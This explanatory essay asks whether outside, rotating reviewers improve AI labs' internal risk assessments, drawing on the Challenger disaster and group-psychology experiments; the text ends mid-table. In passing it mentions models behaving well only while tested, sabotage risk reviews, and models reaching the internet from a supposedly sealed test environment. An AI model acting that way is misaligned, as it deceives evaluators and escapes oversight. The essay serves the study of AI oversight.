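# Rotating outsiders into AI labs' internal risk assessments

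## What is a blind spot in a lab's risk assessment, and who counts as an outsider?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called AI labs, decide largely for themselves how dangerous those models are. They look for a few severe risks: that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, dramatically speed up AI research, or work against its own developers. A model's builders, most of its testers and the executives who approve its release usually work for the same company. Proposals to bring in outsiders and replace them on a schedule, called rotation, are based on the suspicion that people who work closely together miss the same things.

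### How an internal assessment runs

Suppose a lab has trained a new model. A team tests it on biology problems, hacking exercises and research tasks, and has specialists try to get dangerous help from it. The team then has to interpret the results, since a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or only that the testers prompted it badly. The team writes its conclusions into a risk report, where the lab argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. Colleagues comment on the draft, and an executive decides.

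Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, prescribes roughly this order: subject-matter experts assess the risk and draft the report, other staff look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The company usually also asks trusted outside experts for comments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

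This process includes a capability review, which determines what a model can do and whether it has crossed a danger threshold, and a deployment review, which determines whether the lab may use or release the model given its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and treats the adequacy of safeguards as a separate question. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave only a capability verdict when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. That verdict did not settle what safeguards would suffice.

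Both reviews require judgment beyond reading test scores. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". One way to cross the current version of that threshold is for AI progress to run at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have gone without the AI and decide what counts as plausible. In deployment reviews, someone must also judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

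### Where shared errors come from

A blind spot is an error or omission that the members of a group share, so discussion among them does not reveal it. The comment stage is meant to catch ordinary mistakes, which one person makes and another notices. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they miss things for unrelated reasons, all five will miss it about once in 400 times (0.3 to the fifth power is 0.0024). If they all miss it for the same reason, the chance stays at 30 percent however many similar reviewers the lab adds. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases.

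One common reason for a blind spot is that everyone works from the same information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) described a gap in Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run there, and roughly 50,000 people had access. A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no one received a record of suspicious traffic. Anthropic later said its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". When staff went through the transcripts, they found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low and said that other gaps of this kind had become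 more likely. An outside reviewer who read only the February report would probably have missed the gap too, because finding it required either access to the systems or thinking to ask which users the filters did not cover.

Shared training and assumptions can mislead people even when they have the data. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models reached the real internet from an outside testing partner's misconfigured environment, which was supposed to be sealed off. The partner was a separate organisation, but it evidently made the same assumption as Anthropic, that the environment was sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes asking all such partners to commit to a set of best practices.

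The incentive to ship can also create blind spots. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In *System Effects* (2005), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how schedule pressure affected the American space agency NASA. The agency stopped shuttle flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it would not delay them to analyze thoroughly the ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. If labs resemble NASA in this, commercial pressure will mostly affect how they handle borderline results, where a team can choose the convenient reading in good faith.

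### Gradual acceptance: the Challenger case

The remaining source of shared error builds up over years, and Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard account of it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a joint seal failed in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

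Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure at ignition would close the joint. But when they filled a booster case with water in 1977, at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall centre disagreed strongly. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A January 1979 memo criticised Thiokol's position in similar terms, and the Commission found no reply to it. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup seal, but noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum.

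The space shuttle began flying in 1981, and on its second flight hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. The crew returned safely, and the damage did not come up at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the joint had no reliable backup and reclassified it, but flights continued. In 1985, after erosion of a secondary ring showed that a primary one had failed, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flying. Marshall's project manager regularly waived it, for six flights according to the paperwork. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

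Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, studied it, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe return then became evidence in the next review. So each review compared new damage with the damage that the previous review had accepted, rather than with the original standard of no damage. The signs of danger contributed to this because they were, in Vaughan's terms, mixed (a bad flight followed by a clean one), weak (an event so odd that nobody expected it again) and finally routine (erosion so frequent that it looked like normal operation).

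Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she picked the Challenger case as a likely example of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", but she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. Following the rules even made things worse, because people who had completed every required step felt sure that they had done everything possible for safety. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was open to all and was adversarial by design, but it still approved flight after flight because the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their data and analysis. Vaughan calls this dependence "structural secrecy". Nobody was hiding anything, but the seriousness of the problem got lost as information moved up to the senior reviewers.

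Her reading displaced groupthink, in which members of a group keep quiet about their doubts for the sake of harmony. Astronomy magazine recounts that this was how social scientists mostly explained Challenger until 1996. If people in a lab are keeping quiet about doubts, the lab should make it safer to speak. But if they have sincerely stopped seeing a danger, as in her account, encouraging them to speak will bring out little, and somebody with a different starting point has to look.

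The Commission's evidence only partly fits Vaughan's account, though. Some engineers saw the flaw early and put it in writing, and others objected the night before launch. People at NASA came to share a judgment of how much the flaw mattered. NASA also received outside opinions. In 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one of them said that the gap was larger than their experience covered and that NASA should consider a different type of seal. NASA kept the design. A committee that NASA convened in 1980 asked for full-scale tests, including firings with the propellant as cold as 40°F, and NASA answered that its existing and planned tests were enough. This history makes it hard to argue that outsiders would have saved Challenger merely by noticing the problem.

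Labs also change their own standards. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since May 2026 it has covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may meet the old wording but do not meet the new one. Anthropic says the change tracks the real threat better, and that may well be right. But someone reading the two versions side by side for the first time can more easily tell whether the standard was refined or has drifted than people who worked through every revision.

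### Four ways to be an outsider

An insider is a member of the team that builds a model or writes its risk assessment. Everyone else is an outsider in some way, and there are at least four distinct ways: having no stake in the result, having no social tie to the team, coming from a different discipline, and working for a different employer. Thiokol's engineers, for example, didn't work for NASA, but their company had a NASA contract to protect.

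Three kinds of reviewer count as outsiders. An internal outsider works for the lab, on a team that has no part in the model or its assessment. An outside-discipline reviewer has trained in another field, and may or may not work for the lab. An external assessor works for another organisation, and counts as "embedded" if they work inside the lab with access to its systems.

| Reviewer | No stake in the result? | No social tie to the team? | Different discipline? | Different employer? |
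|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal outsider | Partly: no credit for the model, but pay and any shares depend on the lab | Sometimes | Not usually | No |
| Outside-discipline reviewer | Only if independent of the lab | Varies | Yes | Sometimes |
| External assessor | Mostly, unless its income depends on labs | Usually at first, less so once embedded | Not usually | Yes |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) involved several of these people. Four authors wrote the report, which judged the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models to be very low. Two colleagues reviewed it inside the company, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it from outside. The internal review came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team (Anthropic, 2025), which is about as close to an internal outsider as a specialist in the same subject can be.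 All of the reviewers work on AI safety, so they could all fail to question an assumption common to that field.

That seems to be a deliberate trade-off. The reviewers Anthropic looks for must have no financial interest in the company and no relative, partner or housemate there. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. They must also have significant experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, because they need to know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. These rules secure three of the four kinds of distance and largely rule out the fourth.

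None of the four gives a reviewer any information. NASA had an internal safety organisation that depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run its own tests. Its external safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals. An external assessor who sees only the finished risk report is in much the same position as that panel. The assessor can still catch a bad argument. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It is harder for an assessor who sees only the report to notice that a fact is missing.

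### Three claims about why outsiders might help

Vaughan ends her chapter with a proposal. Organisations should have trained sociologists and anthropologists watch them at work and give regular feedback, with the observers "annually replaced by others to avoid seduction by the cultural ethos". If a lab did this and its risk assessments improved, it would be hard to say why, because the proposal bundles three claims together:

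- An outsider's presence helps. Team members may explain themselves more fully and check their reasoning harder with a stranger in the room, even one who contributes no facts. An experiment on this should give every group the same information and vary only whether one member is an outsider.
- The outsider's knowledge helps. The O-ring manufacturers were useful because they knew what gap a seal could bridge. Here the comparison is between reviewers who are equally independent but differ in what they know.
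- Changing the outsider helps. Reviewers who stay may come to see things as the team does. A fair test keeps their number and skill constant and varies how long they have been there.

Vaughan's evidence bears mostly on the claim about changing the outsiders, and it is indirect. She writes that newcomers to an organisation may take over a practice without questioning it, or may object at first and then give in when told that "this is the way we do it here". This is reason to expect outsiders to lose their fresh perspective, and to doubt that they help much before they do, particularly at NASA, which by her account habitually disregarded outside experts. She reports no trial of annual replacement, there or anywhere else. Replacing reviewers also loses knowledge, because a reviewer who leaves after a year takes away what they learned about the lab's models, its tests and where its reports tend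 to lack detail. Rotation could therefore make assessments worse even if outsiders and their knowledge make them better.

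## Do groups judge better with an outsider among them?

Psychologists have come close to testing whether an outsider's mere presence improves a group's judgment, and in the best-known experiment the outsider helped. They have also studied groups in which only the newcomer knew the facts that settled the question, and most of those groups got the answer wrong.

### The fraternity and sorority experiment

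Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale published the best-known test in 2009. They recruited members of American student fraternities and sororities, clubs whose members tend to be strongly loyal to their own house. *Diverse Teams Feel Less Comfortable* (Rock, Grant and Grey, 2016) describes the procedure. Each student first spent 20 minutes alone with the clues to a murder mystery and picked a suspect. Then three members of one house had 20 minutes to agree on an answer. After five minutes, a fourth student joined them, from either the same house or a different one. Afterwards the students rated how well the discussion had gone and how confident they were in their group's choice.

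The researchers also varied whether none, one or two of the three old-timers agreed with the newcomer about the culprit. This let them separate the effect of the newcomer's house from the effect of the newcomer's opinion, since a newcomer from another house might also be the one who disagrees. Two kinds of newcomer and three levels of agreement gave six versions of the four-person group.

Among groups whose original members had not already solved the case, 60 percent named the right suspect when the newcomer came from another house, compared with 29 percent when the newcomer came from their own. But the groups with an outsider thought their discussion had gone less well and were less confident in their answer.

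These percentages are probably less exact than they look, because experiments on whole groups need many participants. Ten groups in each of the six versions would take 240 students and give 30 groups with an outsider and 30 without. With that many groups, a difference of 31 points has a margin of error of about 24 points either way.

The gain came from a change in how the old-timers behaved. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009), the newcomers did not necessarily ask tougher questions, bring new information or hold out for a different view. But an old-timer who agreed with the outsider risked looking disloyal to his friends, so he took care to justify his opinion on its merits. The others also worked harder, because they wanted to resolve the awkwardness. A 2003 working paper by the same researchers, *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, reports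 a matching result. Old-timers who sided with a newcomer from their own group felt validated but did worse than those who didn't, while old-timers who sided with an outsider felt less validated and did well. Scientific American's *For Best Results, Mix It Up* adds that the benefit was greatest when the newcomer agreed with some of the group but not all of it.

If this explanation is right, an outside reviewer could be useful to a lab even without contributing any new facts. Suppose one insider privately thinks that a test was too easy, and an outsider in the meeting thinks so too. The insider then has a reason to spell out the argument, and colleagues have a reason to answer it properly. An outside ally isn't always enough, as Leon Ray found at NASA when an O-ring manufacturer backed him. But the manufacturer gave its opinion from a distance, and the effect that Phillips and her colleagues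 describe depends on dealing with the outsider face to face.

The confidence ratings may matter to a lab as much as the success rates, because readers of a risk report must decide how far to trust its estimate of the risk. Phillips and Apfelbaum (2012), in *Delusions of Homogeneity?*, argue that teams of similar people tend to be overconfident about their performance. Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson, in *Rethinking the Baseline in Diversity Research*, describe a related pattern in the 2009 data. Among groups with an outsider, those that had found the murderer were more confident than those that had not, while groups without an outsider were confident whether or not they were right. Confidence was therefore a better guide to whether an answer was correct in groups with an outsider. The original article did not report this pattern, so it is best treated as a lead until someone sets out to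 test it.

Samuel Sommers's 2006 mock-jury experiment supports the idea that the majority behaves differently in a mixed group. He randomly assigned people to all-white or racially diverse juries and had them deliberate over the same trial. The all-white juries made more factual errors and considered a narrower range of information. According to Rock and colleagues' summary, white jurors themselves went through the facts more carefully when black people sat on the jury.

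### Compared with what?

In the 2009 experiment, every group of three received a fourth member, either an outsider or another housemate, so nobody knows how the original three would have done on their own. The outsider may have improved the discussion, or the housemate may have made it worse, for instance by adding one more friend who agreed with what the group already believed.

Apfelbaum and colleagues think that researchers far too often overlook the effects of similarity in groups. Of the 240 articles on group diversity they sampled, 205 interpreted the main result as an effect of diversity alone, as if a group of similar people were a neutral starting point. In their view, one effect of similarity is a feeling of comfort that people mistake for a sign that the work is going well.

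If a lab's review has four seats and the lab is choosing between another insider and an outsider for the last one, the 2009 comparison is the relevant one under either reading. But a lab deciding whether to add a seat can't get an answer from that experiment.

Two other studies included groups without newcomers, though neither measured accuracy of judgment. In *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, 192 students played a "weakest-link" game in groups of four, where everyone's result depends on the lowest contribution any member makes. A quarter of the groups kept the same members throughout, while in the rest, newcomers replaced two of the four members partway through. The newcomers' arrival reduced trust, which made the groups do worse. Telling the old-timers how the newcomers had performed before reduced this harm, but only if the newcomers also knew the old-timers' history. Replacing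 half of a group is a much bigger change than adding one reviewer, and coordinating effort is a different task from finding errors. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell the team and its new reviewer something about each other's record before they start.

The other study, *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, was a field experiment in schools. Some teams received a new colleague with the usual educational background, some received one with a different background, and some received nobody. Teams with either kind of newcomer reflected more on how they worked than teams with none. Existing staff rated the newcomers with a different background as less cooperative and less competent, although objective measures showed that they performed just as well as the others. A different background therefore brought lower ratings and no apparent extra reflection, which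 is hard to reconcile with the 2009 finding that the benefit comes from the newcomer's difference from the group. The results may differ because this study measured reflection and the 2009 study measured correct answers.

### Facts that only one person holds

In the murder mystery, the newcomers didn't need to know more than the old-timers to contribute. But a lab would often want an outside reviewer because the reviewer knows something the team doesn't. Psychologists study what groups do with such knowledge by using a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool facts that only some of them know to find the right answer.

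*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* contains a compact example, in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is clearly better. But the judges do not all receive the same facts:

| | All three judges know | Each judge alone knows | One judge's view | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
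| Candidate A | 3 weaknesses | 2 strengths | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths | 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

If the judges vote before any discussion, B wins unanimously. Polling more judges with the same kind of partial view would only add votes for the wrong option.

A few facts from the other judges would correct it. Suppose each judge subtracts weaknesses from strengths. At the start A scores −1 and B scores +1, so B leads by two points. Each private fact that another judge brings up shifts the gap by one point in A's favor. Two such facts would level the scores and a third would put A ahead. Each judge's two colleagues hold eight of these facts between them.

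Groups usually fail at hidden-profile tasks anyway. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which statistically pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. The meta-analysis found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each of three judges has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one judge knows comes up 40 percent of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78 percent of the time (one minus 0.6 cubed). Shared facts therefore dominate the conversation even when everybody is honest and cooperative. Social rewards make this worse. People tend to see colleagues who tell them things they already know as more capable, so a low-status member earns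 respect by repeating common knowledge and takes a risk by raising something new.

Longer meetings and bigger groups don't reliably help. Larger groups talk for longer, but they spend a greater share of that time on what everyone already knows. *Groups share information in workplace, but not the ‘right’ information*, ScienceBlog's summary of an analysis led by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus, reports that across 22 years of research, teams tend to discuss information they already have, and teams that talk more are less effective.

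A lab's risk assessment can easily become a hidden profile. Suppose everyone involved has seen the same reassuring test scores. One biology tester also knows that the hardest questions had to be removed from the test, a security engineer knows of a weakness in the access controls, and someone who runs a contractor platform knows that a filter is turned off on it. Each of them could sincerely judge the overall risk to be low, because one problem looks minor against a page of good results. They would have to put the three problems together to see that the risk isn't low.

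### When the newcomer has the answer

Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West tested what happens when the person with the decisive facts has just joined the group. Their study appeared in Communications Psychology in June 2026, and Silicon Canals describes it in detail. Two people met in an online chatroom and spent five minutes discussing what makes a good airline pilot, while a third person watched a nature video. Then all three had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job.

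Everyone received the same notes about the applicants, which made Candidate C look like the weakest. One of the three team members also received information that made C clearly the best, and the experimenters varied whether that person was the newcomer or one of the original pair. When one of the original pair had the extra information, 28.7 percent of teams chose C, compared with only 15 percent when the newcomer had it. The study covered 370 teams, and the 95 percent interval for the effect excluded zero (coefficient −0.77, interval −1.26 to −0.26).

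A team that picked an applicant at random would have been right 25 percent of the time, so teams with an informed newcomer did worse than chance, and teams with an informed insider barely beat it. In a preliminary test with 159 people, individuals who saw all the information considered C the best option 75 percent of the time. The informed member, asked alone, would probably have done much better than the team did after ten minutes of discussion. Being new lowered accuracy, but discussing the question in a group where only one person had the evidence lowered it more.

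Giving the informed member higher status did not clearly help. The researchers gave everyone a fake personality assessment, told them at random that they had scored in the 40th or the 80th percentile, and displayed these ranks before the discussion. Teams chose C 16.0 percent of the time when a low-ranked member held the facts and 23.5 percent when a high-ranked one did. The interval for this difference runs from slightly below zero to a sizeable benefit, so status may well help, but the study was too small to tell. A made-up test score is also a poor substitute for real status, which people normally earn over time.

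The researchers searched the conversations for signs of what went wrong. They measured how closely each person matched the others' use of small words such as articles and pronouns, a subtle form of accommodation. Newcomers with the key facts accommodated slightly less than newcomers without them and reported more conflict over the task. Neither difference appeared among the original members. But newcomers in general accommodated no less than the original pair did, and the main text contains no analysis linking word use to the team's decision, so these measurements do little to explain the 15 percent.

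Other limits matter more. The researchers did not preregister the study (publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data), so somebody should repeat it. Because every original pair had a five-minute conversation, the experiment can't show whether a bond formed in that conversation kept the newcomer's facts out, or whether the label "newcomer" or being outnumbered two to one did. Pairs may also be unusually hard to break into, although the researchers point out that newcomers face a similar penalty in larger teams.

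### Why groups resist people who have just arrived

Older research also suggests that who raises a point affects how a group receives it. In *Group-Directed Criticisms and Recommendations for Change* (2007), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed people criticism of a group, such as a workplace, and varied whether the critic was a newcomer or an old-timer. People resisted the same criticism more when it came from a newcomer. They thought newcomers were less attached to the group and less likely to care about its interests, which largely accounted for the difference. Newcomers could reduce the resistance by distancing themselves from a group they had previously belonged to.

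An external assessor can hardly use that remedy. Assessors are valuable to the public because they remain attached to another organisation, and one who plays down that attachment to win over the team gives up some of the independence that justified the appointment. An internal outsider has an easier time because they already belong to the company and can criticise as a colleague.

In *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (2005), Anne Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine had small groups make paper boats on a miniature assembly line. One member then moved to another group, sometimes bringing a better method. Groups were more likely to adopt a better method when the researchers had encouraged both groups to see themselves as parts of one larger group. Without that shared identity, they generally did not adopt the newcomer's method, even when it would have improved their output.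 The quality of a folding method is much easier to see than the quality of an argument about biological weapons, so a lab should not assume that a good point will be accepted on its merits.

Groups can also get a fresh view by sending insiders out and bringing them back. In *What Do Groups Learn from Their Worldliest Members?* (2000), Deborah Gruenfeld, Paul Martorana and Elliott Fan had some members leave their group temporarily, work in another one and return. Members of all the groups produced more unique ideas after the travellers returned, but the groups were less likely to use the travellers' ideas than they had been before the trip. The travellers produced more unique ideas than those who had stayed, yet their colleagues valued their contributions less and found them more argumentative. The researchers concluded that the travellers' indirect influence may be greater than their direct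 influence. Phillips and her colleagues later found something similar with fraternities.

Kane and Rink (2016) report in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* that scholars reviewing five decades of research on newcomers found that groups seldom use what newcomers know. In their own experiments, they examined the language newcomers use to present themselves as part of the group or apart from it, and found that its effect depends on the newcomer's future prospects there. This is relevant to any plan to replace reviewers on a schedule, because everyone would know from the first day that the reviewer was leaving.

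There is at least one contrary result. Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, ran two experiments in which 231 psychology students solved problems with several conversational agents, computer programs that played the other group members. A new perspective influenced the majority more when it came from a newcomer than from an original member. Perhaps people make allowance for a newcomer's different view because they expect it. The setting also removed most of what makes a newcomer threatening, since participants did not risk losing a friend by agreeing with a program. Resistance to newcomers is therefore common but not universal, and how a group first meets the newcomer might change it.

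### Mixed teams at work

Laboratory groups last for minutes, so their results may not hold for teams that work together for months or years in ordinary organisations. Whether mixed teams perform better there depends a little on how their members differ. Researchers distinguish job-related diversity, such as profession, education or function within a company, from demographic diversity, such as age, sex or race. A reviewer from another discipline adds job-related diversity.

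Scholars have long disagreed about the benefits. *Diverse Backgrounds and Personalities Can Strengthen Groups* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2006) describes a review by Margaret Neale, one of the researchers behind the fraternity experiment, that tried to make sense of 50 years of mixed findings. *Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (Suzanne Bell and colleagues, 2011) pooled the studies by type of difference. Teams whose members came from different functions performed slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.1, and the benefit was strongest in design and product development. Differences in race and sex were associated with slightly worse performance, and differences in age were unrelated to performance.

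A much larger analysis, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues' *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), combined more than 2,600 results from about 600 reports and found an even weaker link. The average correlations of demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity with performance were all positive but below 0.1. The relationship was somewhat more positive for complex tasks, which would include risk assessment.

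A correlation of 0.1 is small. If half of all teams were diverse and half of all teams counted as successful, 55 percent of the diverse teams would succeed, compared with 45 percent of the others. By the same measure, the fraternity result (60 percent against 29) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, at least three times as large as these averages. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since a striking result from a single experiment often shrinks when others repeat it. Part may be real, because organisations did not choose their teams' members at random, and the averages mix jobs where an independent view is useful with jobs where it mostly gets in the way.

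These averages suggest that a lab would gain little from simply making its assessment team more varied. They are weaker evidence about a reviewer whose whole job is to look for errors in one document, because most of the teams in these studies worked together to produce something.

### How both results can hold

An outsider can make insiders think harder about what they already know but have little success telling them anything new. The fraternity groups had enough evidence to find the murderer, and an outsider's presence made the old-timers weigh it more carefully. The chatroom teams lacked the decisive evidence until one member supplied it, and when that member was new, the others mostly failed to take it in.

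Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues (1996) gave a murder mystery to groups of three acquaintances, two acquaintances and a stranger, or three strangers. In some groups everyone had all the clues, and in others each member had several clues that no one else had. When everyone had all the clues, the groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit. When the clues were spread out, the groups with at least two acquaintances did best. Familiarity seems to help people exchange information that only some of them have, but to hurt when they need to think critically about information they all have.

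The groups of two friends and a stranger most resemble a team with an outside reviewer. When the clues were spread among the members, these groups kept the advantage of familiarity, so one stranger apparently did not stop people from sharing. When every member had all the clues, they did not do as well as the groups of strangers. A single outsider may therefore give a team only part of the benefit of unfamiliarity. The 2009 experiment is more encouraging, perhaps because its outsiders were different. Gruenfeld and colleagues used strangers, whereas Phillips and her colleagues used members of another house, so a social boundary separated them from the group.

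This division fits the sources of blind spots in a lab fairly well. When a team has gradually accepted a warning sign, as NASA did with eroded O-rings, the evidence is already in its files, and having to explain it to an outsider might make the team reexamine it. But the February report left out the gap in Anthropic's feedback platforms, so thinking harder about the report would not have exposed it. An outsider who knew of the gap would have had to get the team to act on it, which is what newcomers do worst.

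The experiments also didn't test whether an outsider helps insiders who have the relevant facts but misinterpret them because of their training. The participants had no professional training to overcome, and the puzzles required none. If a whole field misreads a certain kind of test result, an outsider's presence could lead the team to explain the standard misreading more carefully without doubting it.

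### From student groups to risk reviews

The fraternity experiment closely matches some features of a review. The old-timers liked each other, had already formed opinions, and had started to discuss them before the outsider came in. Reviewers of a risk report often arrive at a similar stage, when a draft exists and its writers have a position to defend. The chatroom is more like the typed comments on a shared document that make up much of a review. The people commenting may never meet, and a newcomer, as in the chatroom, can't use tone of voice or eye contact to give a point more weight.

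But the tasks differ from a risk review in ways that could push the results in either direction. The students knew their murder mystery had a culprit, whereas people who assess a model do not know whether there is anything to find and may never learn whether they missed something. The students also had nothing at stake beyond some discomfort. An insider at a lab may have colleagues who want to release the model next week, and then agreeing with an outside critic has real consequences. The insider might argue the point with care, as the fraternity members did, or might say nothing.

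Outside reviewers have advantages that the newcomers in these experiments lacked. They have a title, a formal reason to be there and weeks instead of minutes. They are usually specialists, and the team knows it, whereas the only sign of a chatroom newcomer's expertise was, at best, a percentile score on a fake test. Reviewers can also put an objection in writing and attach the evidence, so they don't have to rely on a ten-minute conversation in which the others could pass over a decisive fact.

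Most importantly, a reviewer at a lab doesn't have to persuade the group. The chatroom teams had to decide together, but the executives who decide at a lab can read an outside reviewer's opinion separately from the team's. In Phlegar and colleagues' preliminary test, individuals who had all the facts chose correctly three times out of four, so a lab that relies on an outsider's knowledge would do well to collect the outsider's verdict before any meeting. It could then hold the meeting too, for the outsider's effect on everyone else. That effect seems to require a real person with a real opinion, and whether someone assigned to disagree could produce it is a separate question.

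These experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts. The outsiders in the fraternity experiment stayed for 15 minutes. If old-timers argue more carefully because they feel uneasy about agreeing with a stranger, the effect should fade as the stranger becomes a colleague. Meanwhile, the team should grow more willing to listen to that person's facts. A reviewer may therefore prompt the most careful argument months before the team is most willing to learn from them.

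## Would a devil's advocate, a procedure or an AI reviewer do as well?

An outside reviewer needs time to learn how a lab works and access to confidential material. A lab could instead tell one of its own staff to argue against the risk report, change how its reviewers record their opinions, or give the draft to an AI model. All of these are easier, and researchers have tested several of them on small groups.

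### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to attack whatever the group favors. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a rival position. If a team has concluded that its model is below a danger threshold, a devil's advocate would look for flaws in that conclusion, while a critic using dialectical inquiry would also make the strongest case that the model is above it.

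Both techniques have a decent record. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk and a 1996 review by Katzenstein as evidence that the techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the earlier research in the same way. They compare the techniques with approaches in which a group relies on expert advice that nobody sets out to challenge, which is roughly the position of executives who read only the team's own report. But Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites the same Katzenstein review for the view that the evidence is mixed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that the techniques give a discussion more structure, so any benefit may not come from the disagreement.

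In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested devil's advocacy on a task where group members had to pool facts that only some of them knew. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is better hidden.

### Why people discount an assigned critic

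Authentic dissent is disagreement by someone who believes what they are saying. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that anyone could imitate it, and she describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and every participant favored less than $150,000. The messages they received were pre-programmed. Some participants saw only agreement, while others saw "person B" argue for a high award, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere B had more ideas of their own and considered both sides,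 while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

Perhaps they just doubted that B meant it. So in the later experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues included a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. But participants found more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter had not been assigned the role.

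Nemeth explains that a role-player shows no courage and can't be persuaded to change position, so people don't engage in the same way. The social pressure that Phillips and her colleagues describe would also be missing, since agreeing with a colleague who is playing a part doesn't make anyone look disloyal. A lab that relies on a devil's advocate could therefore become more confident in its report because the report survived an objection that nobody took seriously.

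These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, though, and a team with more ideas isn't necessarily right more often. The dissenter was also only text on a screen. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey had 201 employees and managers hold real discussions in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, and others contained a real minority. The researchers also varied whether groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option.

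### Real disagreement and right answers

The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did measure accuracy. Much as in Phlegar and colleagues' later study, students read partial notes about four applicants for a pilot's job and wrote down which one they preferred. The experimenters then formed groups of three based on these preferences, so any disagreement within a group was real.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
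|---|---|
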